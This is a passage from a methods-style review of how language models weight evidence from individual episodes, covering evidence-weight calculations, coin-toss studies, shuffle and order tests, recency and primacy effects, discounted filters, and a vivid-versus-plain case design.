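| One success | 85.6% | 85.7% | 1.1 | +0.4 |

The failure lowered the estimate by 6.2 points (95% margin of error about ±1.5 points). It should have fallen by about 0.4 points, so this model clearly overweighted the failure. The resulting average estimate of 79.1% would have been about right after 20 failures in a row. The success had no clear effect, and the neutral passage made little difference, so added text alone doesn't explain the fall.

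The standard deviation after the failure is also about three times as large as in the other rows. The tester should look at the 30 individual answers, because the model may have calculated correctly in some runs and answered 75% or lower in others. If the fall disappears with reasoning mode on, the model can do the calculation but doesn't reliably do it when it answers straight away.

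## Testing whether weight follows the number of episodes

A new observation should change an estimate less when the estimate already rests on many observations. Suppose a tool has succeeded in 6 of 8 runs and then fails once. With a uniform prior, its estimated success rate should fall from 70.0% to 63.6%. If it had succeeded in 48 of 64 runs, the same failure should lower the estimate only from 74.2% to 73.1%. A model whose estimate drops by about six points in both cases is using the proportion of successes and ignoring the number of runs.

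The first estimate can't show whether a model accounts for the number of episodes, because the model can answer 74% after 64 runs without considering how many runs there were. The tester has to add new evidence and see how far the estimate moves. A batch of new observations works better than a single run, because after a long record one run should move the estimate by only about one point, and many models' answers vary by more than that from one call to the next.

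### How to calculate evidence weight

Li and colleagues did this in *Same Answer, Different Future*, the study that compared lists of coin tosses with counts. They showed a model n old tosses and then m new ones, asked for the probability of heads, and repeated this with different shares of heads in each part. Then they fitted an equation to the answers:

estimate = c + a × (share of heads in old tosses) + S × (share of heads in new tosses)

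Here a is the influence that the old evidence still has, S is the influence of the new evidence, and c is a constant. (This a is unrelated to the one in Beta(a, b).) The evidence weight of the old tosses is

w = m × a / S

An ideal Bayesian observer whose prior is worth w₀ observations estimates the probability of heads as the total number of heads, including those in the prior, divided by w₀ + n + m. The old tosses therefore have an influence of a = n/(w₀ + n + m), and the new tosses have an influence of S = m/(w₀ + n + m). The denominators cancel, which leaves w = n.

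Take 32 old tosses, 16 new ones and a uniform prior, which is worth 2 observations. The denominator is 50, so a is 0.64, S is 0.32, and w is 16 × 0.64/0.32 = 32. The correct estimates are:

| | 4 heads in 16 new tosses | 12 heads in 16 new tosses |
|---|---|---|
| **8 heads in 32 old tosses** | 26% | 42% |
| **24 heads in 32 old tosses** | 58% | 74% |

Changing the old share from a quarter to three quarters raises the estimate by 32 points, and the same change to the new share raises it by 16. If a model's answers rose by 20 points in both cases, w would be 16, so the model would be treating 32 old tosses as if they were 16. New episodes count for too much relative to old ones when w is below n, and for too little when it is above n.

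Because w is a ratio, it doesn't change if a model squeezes all its answers towards 50%. It also doesn't change if a model overreacts equally to old and new evidence, so a tester should report S as well to detect this.

By the same formula, one new failure should lower an estimated success rate by 1/(w + 1) of its value, where w now includes the prior. In the invented results for the tool with 240 runs, the estimate was 79.1% after a failure and 85.3% after the neutral passage, which means the imaginary model gave the 240 runs the weight of about 13.

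### What 64 coin tosses were worth

Li and colleagues tested nine open models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters, with reasoning mode off. They told the models that the coin had a fixed, unknown probability of heads and that the tosses were independent. The old evidence was either a record, which listed every outcome in order, or a summary, which gave only the counts. Sixteen new tosses followed, with either 4 or 12 heads. The researchers then asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how probable heads was on the next toss. An ideal observer would give the same number for both.

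Across both questions, the nine models gave 64 tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when presented as a record, and between 9 and 151 when presented as a summary. Larger models did no better. The weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest.

For the six smaller models, the researchers also compared 8 old tosses with 64. These are the weights for the question about the next toss. They come from a slightly different set of tosses, so two of the weights for 64 old tosses fall just outside the range above.

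| Model | Record of 8 | Record of 64 | Summary of 8 | Summary of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 17 | 24 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.1 | 32 | 6.4 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.3 | 20 | 7.6 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.4 | 55 | 5.2 | 32 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0 | 22 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.0 | 28 | 7.7 | 108 |

When the model read the tosses as a list, 64 counted for more than 8. But most of the weights in the record columns are too low, and in the bottom three models, a record of 8 tosses had almost no influence after 16 new ones. With summaries, the number of tosses sometimes made very little difference. Llama-3.1-8B gave a summary of 64 tosses no more weight than a summary of 8, as expected if it used the proportion and ignored the total. Qwen3.8-27B made the opposite error with 64 tosses, changing its estimate too little in response to the new evidence.

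The three largest models treated records and summaries about equally on this question, but they still gave 64 tosses only the weight that 21 to 32 should get. Their S was between 0.32 and 0.38 instead of the correct 0.20, so the new tosses moved their estimates 1.6 to 1.9 times as far as they should have.

When the question was about the next 100 tosses, the same three models had average weights of 37, 100 and 9, each taken over 64 weights. These averages combine very different answers. Qwen3-235B, whose average was 100, repeated the old proportion in 74% of its answers. In others it added the two sets of counts or followed the new tosses. It underweights new evidence in some runs and overweights it in others, so its average weight doesn't describe either behavior.

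### The effect of a line break

The position of the new tosses on the page also mattered a great deal. In one test, Li and colleagues read the probability of heads directly from the model's next token, after a record of 64 tosses. The correct S is again 0.20. When the 16 new tosses had their own line with a heading, S was 0.36 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.71 for Qwen3-8B and 0.76 for Qwen3.8-27B, about two to four times the correct value. When the same tosses continued the line of the old record, S fell to 0.00, 0.08 and 0.18, which means the first two models nearly ignored them.

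This could matter for agents, because a failed tool call usually arrives as a separate message, while earlier results may be grouped in a log. *Same Answer, Different Future* doesn't test agents, but a tester could easily present the same failure as the last line of the log in one run and as a new message in another.

*BayesBench* (2026) uses a format closer to this. It delivers coin flips either one per message or several per message, and gives the running totals in the final message before asking for a prediction. A test of whether a model can keep count itself would have to omit those totals.

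Some evidence also suggests that small batches of new tosses count for more per toss. In Qwen3.8-27B's next-token probabilities, a record of 64 tosses counted as 15 when weighed against 8 new ones, 21 against 16, and 27 against 32. The study didn't test fewer than 8 new tosses, but if this trend continues down to a single toss, one new episode would have even more influence than the main results suggest.

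In all these tests the new tosses come last, so a low weight might come from a preference for recent evidence rather than a failure to take numbers into account. The line-break result suggests that recency isn't the whole explanation, because the new tosses came last in both layouts.

### Where the weight comes from

Li and colleagues suggest that these models reread the earlier text each time they answer, instead of keeping a running count of the evidence behind an estimate. The weight given to old evidence therefore depends on each rereading.

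To test the rereading account, researchers hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from everything that came after the record in Llama-3.1-8B. The model had already processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, so it could in principle have carried a count forward. But the weight of the record fell from 14.4 to 4.2, and the influence of its share of heads on the current answer fell by about the same proportion. This fits the rereading account, although it doesn't rule out a separate store of weight elsewhere in the model.

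They also changed answers without adding any text, using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to shift its output. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, this produced the same prediction as a real record would have. Sixteen new tosses then mostly erased the change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. But in Qwen3.8-27B, the change persisted after new evidence at least as well as the effect of a natural record did, so the account may not apply equally to every architecture.

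The clearest support comes from reasoning mode. When three of the models could reason before answering the next-toss question, they weighted 64 tosses as if they were 58 to 67, and 16 tosses as if they were 15 or 16, whether they had read a record or a summary. In their reasoning, they almost always wrote down the old and new counts and added them. They sometimes miscounted a long record and used the wrong count. Qwen3-32B once counted 26 heads instead of 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%, a much smaller error than the models made without reasoning.

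### Proprietary models

An appendix reports tests of three commercial models, which the researchers could study only through their written answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning off, gave a record of 64 a weight of 67 or 72, depending on the question, but gave a summary only 49 or 39. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, also with reasoning off, gave weights between 58 and 64. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the record and the summary a weight of 66 on both questions.

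These results are far better than those of the open models. Qwen3-235B, for instance, gave a record of 64 a weight of 16 or 18 when it answered in the same format. But users can't switch off reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5, and it reasoned on 98% of the prompts, typically for about 150 tokens. Gemini 4 Argon reasoned on 5% even with reasoning switched off. So it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better direct answers and how much from counting before answering.

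The one clear remaining error is GPT-6 Sol's treatment of summaries. If an agent's log says "400 of 400 queries succeeded" instead of listing the queries, a model like this might give too much weight to a later failure. But the error is moderate. Even if the model gave the 400 queries only half their proper weight, one timeout would raise the estimated failure rate to about 1%, so this error alone wouldn't explain why an agent would call the database unreliable.

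### When the prompt also states a rate

In an earlier study, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) judged much weaker models more favourably. They measured next-token probabilities in small open models, most with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Three flips in the prompt brought the probabilities much closer to those of a biased coin, but they still didn't match after 100 flips. The researchers concluded that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from bad priors.

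Their own measurements give some reason to doubt this. They fitted an update rule that multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a discount factor γ before adding each new flip. When γ is 1, the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating. The fitted values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

Under this rule, the total weight of past flips can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), however many there are. This limit is about 11 flips for the highest value of γ and 1.4 for the lowest. With γ at 0.91, 8 flips count as much as about 6 undiscounted flips, and 64 count as much as about 11. A model that follows such a rule updates on each flip but can't accumulate much evidence. However, the flips used for fitting came from a coin that changed from 75% heads to 25% halfway through. A reader who thought a coin might change should also discount old flips.

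Gupta and colleagues also told the models how often the coin landed on heads. This had little effect on models without instruction tuning, but a few example flips had a strong effect. Whether episodes appear to override a stated base rate depends on how the model's estimate is measured. In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B's next-token probability followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74 and a stated rate with a slope of 0.01, where 1 means that it follows perfectly. When the same model was asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, the slopes were 0.02 for the record and 0.99 for the stated rate.

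Li and colleagues' stated rates came from a source with a known record of accuracy, and new tosses could contradict them. In the three commercial models, a stated rate carried only as much weight as 0.7 to 2.1 tosses. Giving up the stated rate is often correct here, so this low weight is not necessarily base-rate neglect. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time says that a coin lands on heads 25% of the time, and 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads. If every rate is equally likely when the source is wrong, the probability that the source was right should fall from 95% to about 1%. Giving a stated rate little weight is therefore an error only if the new evidence is compatible with that rate, or if the prompt gives the rate a stronger basis.

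### Questions about sample size

Researchers can also ask models directly about sample size, as psychologists have done with people. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked language models three such questions from papers published between 1974 and 1990, and collected 100 answers from each model to each question. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were right every time. GPT-4 was right every time on the first two questions and wrong every time on the third, where it gave the typical human answer. Llama 3 70B was right 88% of the time on the first, 0% on the second and 100% on the third.

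All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones would probably do better, but the pattern of errors is still useful. A model that understood why sample size matters should not score 100% on two versions of the idea and 0% on another, so success on one question is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next. The 100 repetitions don't help, since they mostly measure the same answer again.

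Bini and colleagues also ran a forecasting test, whose answers are less likely to have been in the training data than those of the classic questions. They showed models a graph of 40 past values of a random series, in which each value depends partly on the one before it, and asked for forecasts. The smaller models they tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, forecast as if the series were more persistent than it was, as people do, so their forecasts stayed too close to the latest value. The larger models of that generation came close to the true persistence, but their forecasts got worse when they were told more about how the series was generated.

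### Too little generalisation from one example

The number game seems to show the opposite, since o1-mini generalised too little from a single example. Bazigaran and Sohn found that its answers fitted a maximum-likelihood rule better than a full Bayesian model. This rule ignores the prior and picks whichever concept makes the examples most probable. After the single example 10, that concept is "only the number 10", because any larger concept would also allow other numbers, making 10 less probable. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B generalised even less systematically than o1-mini.

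Maximum likelihood would have the opposite effect on an estimate of a rate. If three random patients all have a disease, the rate that makes this most probable is 100%, and if a new tool fails on its first call, the success rate that makes this most probable is 0%. Ignoring the prior can therefore make a model generalise very narrowly in one task and far too broadly in another, so the number game isn't strong evidence that models give single cases too little weight in general. It shows that models may handle single cases badly, and that the direction of the error depends on what they are asked to infer.

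### Eighty examples that failed to correct an assumption

In a more realistic task, the model has to learn from examples which facts about a person matter. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, asked four models which of two simulated patients should have priority. Each patient had several numeric fields with medical-sounding names. Some fields predicted the patient's risk. Others tended to differ between two hidden groups and, in the main test, predicted nothing. Each model first saw 80 other patients with their risk scores.

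The researchers measured how much a model relied on the useless fields by changing them to the values the patient would have had in the other group and checking how often the model's choice changed. They compared the result with a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 examples. With 12 fields per patient, switching groups changed the regression's probability of choosing the patient by 0 percentage points on average. It changed the probability by 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

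Then the researchers made these fields gradually more predictive. The regression's reliance on them rose from 0 to 23 points, but the models' reliance barely changed. Averaged over Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, it rose by only 0.05 points for each point in the regression. DeepSeek relied on the fields by 24 points when they were useless and by 21 when the regression supported 23. The last two figures are close only because the regression's reliance had risen to near DeepSeek's existing level.

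This is excessive reliance on irrelevant information, but it probably isn't overweighting of episodes. The models seem to have assumed from the start that higher numbers mean sicker patients, and to have given the 80 cases too little weight to correct that assumption. When the researchers replaced the numbers with labels from "level 1" to "level 4", Claude's reliance was 8.6 points. With arbitrary two-letter codes for the same categories, it was −1.5 points. Reliance was also higher with the level labels than with the codes in the other three models.

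The effect of adding examples complicates this. When the useless fields had names related to neighbourhoods and jobs, Claude's reliance on them was −1.0 points without examples and 18.6 with 80. It was still 15.7 when Wu and Xiao constructed the examples so that these fields had exactly zero correlation with risk, so the examples changed the model's choices even though they contained no correlation to learn from. With neutral names, using 12 examples instead of 80 lowered Claude's reliance by 14.6 points. That isn't a clean test of the number of examples, because the fields happened to be negatively correlated with risk in that set of 12.

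### Testing for stereotypes from a few outcomes

Wu and Xiao never showed the models which group a patient belonged to, so we can't tell from their results whether a model would form a stereotype about a group after seeing a few of its members. That would be a direct case of inferring a global fact from episodes. Suppose 10% of borrowers in a country default, and a prompt describes three randomly chosen borrowers from one town, two of whom defaulted. A tester could then ask the model to estimate the default rate for the whole town.

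The correct answer depends on how much default rates differ between towns. If the rates mostly lie between 5% and 16%, as in a Beta(10, 90) distribution, the estimate should rise from 10% to 11.7%. If they vary as widely as in a Beta(1, 9) distribution, it should rise to 23%. The prompt therefore needs to show how much the rates vary, for example by listing those of many other towns.

The tester should then repeat the question with different labels, including real towns, invented ones and social groups. A model that overweights three cases will give too high an estimate for every label. If its estimates are too high only for certain groups, a stereotype learned in training is the more likely explanation. The tester could also reverse the outcomes, so that all three borrowers repay, to see whether favourable cases shift the estimate as much as unfavourable ones.

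### Summaries that claim more than the study found

A scientific study is also an episode, in that it reports what happened to particular people at a particular time. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked whether language models keep a study's conclusions limited to those people and that time when summarising it. They collected 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles, written by ten models. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

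Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When simply asked for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B included such a conclusion in 89 summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65, DeepSeek in 46 and Claude 2 in 19. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the number for most of those tested with that prompt. DeepSeek's rose to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's to 80, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Model summaries of full medical articles also had nearly five times the odds of containing such a conclusion as expert-written summaries of the same articles.

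This is good evidence that the models of early 2025 often dropped the limits on a claim, but weaker evidence that they overestimated how widely the result held. A model might write "the drug reduces pain" instead of "the drug reduced pain" simply because summaries are often in the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee also used the original text as the standard, without judging whether a broader claim would have been justified.

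Their research questions don't cover whether the number of participants makes a difference, and testing this would connect the finding to evidence weight. A tester could take one abstract, change the sample from 20 patients to 2,000, adjust the margins of error to match, and ask the model to summarize each version and estimate the probability that a second study would find the same effect. If the summaries make equally broad claims but the probabilities differ as they should, the problem is mainly in how the model writes. If the probabilities don't differ either, the model is ignoring the sample size.

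## Testing whether the order of episodes matters

Observations are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable. Runs of a tool are exchangeable if its success rate never changes and no run affects another. The estimate of that rate should then depend only on the numbers of successes and failures. With a uniform prior, eight successes and two failures give an estimate of 75% in any order. A tester can therefore check a model without knowing the right answer. They can shuffle the episodes, ask the same question again, and see whether the model's estimate changes more than it does when the order stays the same.

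Before reordering the episodes, the tester should remove dates and run numbers, which would reveal the original order. All the episodes should stay in one block of text, because in the coin-toss tests a line break alone changed how much the new tosses influenced the model's estimate.

A model that fails the shuffle test is not an exact Bayesian reasoner about exchangeable data. But *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that its predictions can still be close to Bayesian ones, so it matters how much they change when the episodes are shuffled. Passing doesn't show that the model weights the episodes correctly either. A model that uses only the proportion of successes will pass, even though it ignores the number of runs.

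*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests a related requirement, the martingale property, and reports violations in leading models of the time. Under this property, a model's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates it would give after each possible next outcome, weighted by its probabilities for those outcomes. For example, if the estimate is 70% after 6 successes in 8 runs, it should become 72.7% after another success and 63.6% after a failure. The weighted average is 0.7 × 72.7% + 0.3 × 63.6% = 70%. If both changes were twice as large, the average would still be 70%, so this test can miss overweighting too.

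### What reordering does to models' answers

In 2021 Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-3 had a recency effect. When a prompt contained a few worked examples, the last ones influenced the model's answer more than equally informative earlier ones. For example, if the last film reviews in the prompt were negative, the model was more likely to call the next review negative.

Order still matters in newer models, but its effect is less simple. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-5 nano with ten sets of worked examples, each in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 points across sets, so reordering the examples changed accuracy nearly as much as replacing them. No type of order was best in every case, and the best order for one set of maths problems was no better than average on another.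 Because the study measured accuracy, its results don't show whether early or late examples had more influence.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They showed models ten experimental results and asked how probable a biological hypothesis was, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene. One result strongly supported the hypothesis and the other nine were neutral. They put the strong result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10 and kept the neutral ones in the same order.

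The effects were small. For an estimate near 50%, Claude Opus 5's answer was about 1.6 percentage points lower when the strong result came first than when it came later. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no detectable difference. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, showed a primacy effect, meaning that earlier items had more influence. Its answer was about 4 points higher when the strong result came first. This difference was about 1 point when the model reasoned before answering.

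However, every model in the study without special training, including GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its estimates more than the outcomes justified. A model can therefore treat all positions alike and still overweight each episode.

Order may matter more when the evidence conflicts. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models equal amounts of evidence for and against what they already believed. The models tended to keep their prior belief more often when the supporting documents came first. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a model the same data points in different orders and found that its final predictions could differ. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, reached the same final state each time, which confirms that the orders contained the same information.

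### The discounted filter

Several researchers describe recency effects with a discounted filter, which is Bayes' rule with gradual forgetting. For each new observation, it does the following:

1. Take the current belief, which gives a probability density to each possible rate *p*.
2. Raise the density to a power γ between 0 and 1, and rescale it so that the total probability is 1 again. This flattens the belief and makes it less certain.
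3. Update the flattened belief on the new observation with Bayes' rule.

Starting from a uniform prior, the density after h hits and m misses is proportional to p^h × (1−p)^m. Raising this to the power γ gives p^(γh) × (1−p)^(γm), which multiplies both counts by γ before the new observation adds 1 to one of them. Gupta and colleagues fitted this rule to coin flips. The latest observation counts as 1, the one before it as γ, the one before that as γ², and so on, so the total can't exceed 1/(1−γ), which is ten observations when γ is 0.9. With that γ, the estimate for the tool with eight successes and two failures is 78.6% if the failures came first and 65.9% if they came last. Without the discounting, it would be 75% in either order. For the tool with 206 successes in 240 runs, one more failure would lower the estimate by about 7 points instead of 0.4, assuming the earlier failures were evenly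 spread.

In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) fitted this filter to Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models received 100 observations one at a time and predicted each from those before it. In one task the observations were rolls of a die that favoured one face, and in the other they were random numbers with an average of 2. At observation 51, the die began to favour a different face and the average dropped to −2.

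The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model, and the filter described their predictions well. The instruction-tuned versions discounted old evidence more. Gupta and colleagues' coin-flip study found the same for two of these families, with instruction tuning lowering γ from 0.88 to 0.47 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.49 to 0.31 in Gemma-2-2B. But it raised γ from 0.69 to 0.91 in Mistral-7B.

These results don't show that the models forget too much. Zhang and colleagues' two tasks both changed halfway through, as did the coin in the earlier study, so any model that adapted to the change would look as if it had discounted the first half. To detect a bias, the researchers would have had to run the same tasks without a change.

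### Overreacting to the latest value in a series

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had Qwen3-32B play a forecasting game that economists designed for people. Each value equals the previous value times a persistence ρ, plus random noise, so the best forecast of the next value is ρ times the latest one. If the latest value is 30 and ρ is 1, the best forecast is 30. If ρ is 0, the best forecast is 0, because the latest value contains no information about the next one.

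In each of 40 rounds, the model read the last 40 values and forecast the next two. It therefore forecast each value twice, once before and once after seeing the value that preceded it. The difference is the revision, and the researchers fitted

outcome − latest forecast = a + b × revision

If the model used each new value correctly, b would be 0. A negative b means that when the model raises its forecast, the outcome tends to fall below it, which is a sign of overreaction. For Qwen3-32B, b ranged from −0.46 when ρ was 0 to −0.26 when ρ was 1. People had shown the same pattern.

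But b is an imperfect measure. Random error in the forecasts also makes it negative, because a forecast that happens to be too high produces both an upward revision and an outcome below the forecast. Another problem is that Gao and colleagues asked the model for the expected change rather than the next value. When ρ is 0 and the latest value is 30, the right answer is −30. If the model cautiously answers −10, its implied forecast is 20, which looks like an overreaction to the 30.

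Their test with share prices is clearer evidence. Qwen3-32B read a company's monthly returns for the past year, without its name or any dates, and forecast the next month's return. Each extra percentage point in the latest month raised the forecast by 0.39 points, compared with 0.11 for the month before and 0.03 for the oldest month. Real returns tended to reverse slightly from one month to the next, so the model was leaning in the wrong direction. (Forecasts of real events add the problem of how to weigh recent news.)

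Changing the prompt helped little. Telling the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" raised the weight of the latest month to 0.43, while a paragraph warning against extrapolation lowered it to 0.23. In the forecasting game, the same warning moved b only to a range of −0.44 to −0.15.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, worked much better. Gao and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters on about 30,000 rounds of the game, with the best possible forecast as the target. On new series, b was between −0.07 and −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the share prices, they trained on returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested on returns from 2016 to 2024. The weight of the latest month fell from 0.39 to −0.12, which fits the tendency of returns to reverse.

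In both cases the training data closely resembled the test data, so we can't tell from the study whether a model fine-tuned on the game would respond any better to a failed tool call.

### Repeated choices

A model that follows the latest outcome can also give rare events too little weight. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, choose between two options 100 times. After each choice, the model saw the results of both options. In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B earned 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points the other 10% of the time. B loses 0.1 points per round on average, but the models chose it in 74% to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and the format, compared with 71% for people.

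Right after B had lost 10 points, the models gave the loss a great deal of weight and mostly avoided B. One round later, they gave it nearly none. Since most rounds don't directly follow a loss, they chose B too often overall.

Across four tasks, the rule "pick whichever option paid more last time" matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices and 67% of people's. In a task where the higher-paying option changed at random, the rule matched every choice both models made in an ordinary chat. In the same task, Gemini chose the better option 61% of the time when each prompt listed the full history, and 50% in the chat. So part of the problem may be that the models made poor use of results scattered over a long conversation.

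Following the last outcome would make sense if the payoffs kept changing. They didn't, but neither the models nor the people could have known this at the start.

### Strong evidence followed by weak evidence

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models act as the court in criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. The models read the evidence in three rounds and decided after each round whether to convict. The evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first in one condition and last in the other.

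All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first. Conviction rates fell sharply when weaker evidence followed the strongest evidence. The order still mattered when the prompt included an instruction to follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues call this a primacy bias, in which models discount later evidence that conflicts with their first impression.

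This interpretation has two problems. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases when the strongest evidence came first and 22% when it came last, but by then it had read different evidence in the two conditions. Only the verdicts after the third round are based on the same evidence in different orders. A sharp fall in convictions after weak evidence is also the opposite of what we would expect if the court discounted later evidence.

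The fall in the probability of guilt could be correct if the later evidence favoured the defence. If that evidence was weak but still pointed to guilt, the models may have averaged the strength of the evidence instead of adding it up. They may also have inferred that the prosecution had nothing stronger, which can be reasonable. To separate these explanations from an effect of order, a tester could present a strong piece of evidence alone, with a weak piece before it, and with the same weak piece after it, asking for the probability of guilt only at the end of each version. If both combinations give a lower probability than the strong piece alone, order isn't the cause.

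### Episodes in the middle of the prompt

An early episode may also have little influence because the model fails to retrieve it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) put five short sequences into a long text of random tokens, 200 tokens apart. All five shared a middle token but began and ended differently. The researchers then repeated the first two tokens of one sequence and measured the probability the model gave to that sequence's last token.

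Most of the seven small open models found the right sequence, but less reliably when it was in the middle of the prompt. Four did best with sequences near the end. In a simpler test with one repeated token, Mistral favoured late occurrences and Falcon-Mamba early ones. When the researchers disabled the induction heads, which match a token with its earlier occurrences and copy what came next, the models often confused the sequences.

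*Lost in the Middle* (2025) suggests that the advantages of early and recent items have different causes. It links the advantage of recent items to training text in which the needed information is usually nearby. The advantage of early items seems to come largely from reading only in one direction. When trained to recall lists, a model that read from start to end developed this advantage, but a model that read the whole list in both directions did not.

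Recalling random tokens is much simpler than estimating a rate, so these results don't measure how much weight a model gives to the episodes it finds. To separate retrieval from weighting, a tester can ask the model, in a separate call, to list every failure in the log. If it leaves out the ones in the middle, the problem is retrieval. If it lists them all but its estimate still depends on their position, the problem is how it weighs them.

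### Separating adaptation from bias

The main defence of recency effects is that the world changes, so old evidence is worth less. *Instability and Information* (2015) describes an experiment in which people's responses fit a model that assumes change but not one that assumes stability. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) proposes agents that deliberately forget old evidence by using a discounted filter. A discount factor γ of 0.999, for example, gives a memory of 1,000 observations. The best value of γ depends on how quickly the facts change.

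Language models can also adapt well to a real change. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model read 1,000 random numbers with an average of 300, followed by numbers with an average of 700. Its predictions soon centred on 700, though they stayed widely spread for a while longer. If it had weighted all the numbers equally, its estimate would have been only about 336 after 100 of the new numbers.

To separate adaptation from bias, the tester has to tell the model whether the process is stable. In half of the prompts, the tester should state that the tool's success rate never changes and that runs are independent. In the other half, the tester should state that the tool has bad spells, how common they are and how long they last.

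The log also has to be believable. If all six failures in a log of 60 runs come at the end, a sensible reader will doubt that the tool is stable, since a random order would put them all there only about once in 50 million times. A log with a single failure avoids this problem, because a stable tool is equally likely to fail on any run.

The table gives the probability that the next run succeeds, after 20 runs with one failure. The stable tool's success rate has a uniform prior. The tool with bad spells is the one from the earlier example, which succeeds 90% of the time in normal periods and 20% in bad spells.

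| Position of the failure | Correct, stable tool | Correct, tool with bad spells | Discounted filter, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 90.9% | 89.4% | 89.5% |
| Run 10 | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| Run 20 | 90.9% | 85.8% | 81.5% |

If the tool is stable, a model that adapts correctly will give the same answer for all three positions of the failure. If bad spells are possible, it will lower its estimate by about 4 points when the failure is in the last run. A model whose estimate falls by 8 points in both versions is giving recent runs extra weight regardless of whether bad spells are possible.

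Two studies from earlier sections included such a statement, and their results suggest that both explanations are partly right. In Nakayashiki's test with two tools, saying that failures were independent one-off events removed most of the effect of the model's own advice. In the coin-toss tests, the prompt specified that the probability of heads was fixed, but many of the open models still gave new tosses too much weight when they answered without reasoning first.

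## Testing vivid cases against statistics

A vivid report may sway a reader more than a dull one, but it often contains more information too. A page of error messages about a timeout is more striking than the line "one query timed out", and it may also reveal what went wrong. If a model reacts more strongly to the page, that could be good reasoning. To separate the effect of vividness from that of information, a tester has to add detail or emotion that makes a case more striking without changing what it implies about the global fact.

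Testing the effect of vividness is harder than varying the number or order of episodes, because almost any detail could be evidence of something. A severe side effect suggests that a drug is strong, so it may also suggest that side effects are common. A moving story may make a reader suspect that someone chose it to persuade them.

### One item in four versions

A two-by-two design varies whether the case is plain or vivid and whether the prompt states a base rate. Here is one item in all four versions:

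1. Plain case, no base rate: "Doctors are studying a new migraine tablet. They promised to describe one randomly chosen new patient, whatever happened. She was 58 and got a rash on her arms. It began on a Tuesday morning. A nurse wrote the dates on a standard form and put it in the second drawer of the office cabinet."
2. Vivid case, no base rate: "Doctors are studying a new migraine tablet. They promised to describe one randomly chosen new patient, whatever happened. She was 58 and got a rash on her arms. It began on the morning of her daughter's wedding. She hid her arms under a borrowed shawl and wept in the car while guests took photographs."
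3. Plain case, base rate stated: "Doctors are studying a new migraine tablet. Of the first 200 patients, whom they chose at random, 30 got a rash. They promised to describe one randomly chosen new patient, whatever happened. She was 58 and got a rash on her arms. It began on a Tuesday morning. A nurse wrote the dates on a standard form and put it in the second drawer of the office cabinet."
4. Vivid case, base rate stated: "Doctors are studying a new migraine tablet. Of the first 200 patients, whom they chose at random, 30 got a rash. They promised to describe one randomly chosen new patient, whatever happened. She was 58 and got a rash on her arms. It began on the morning of her daughter's wedding. She hid her arms under a borrowed shawl and wept in the car while guests took photographs."

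Every version ends with the same question: "What percentage of patients who take this tablet get a rash?" The plain and vivid endings have the same number of words, and the wedding makes the rash more upsetting but not more severe.

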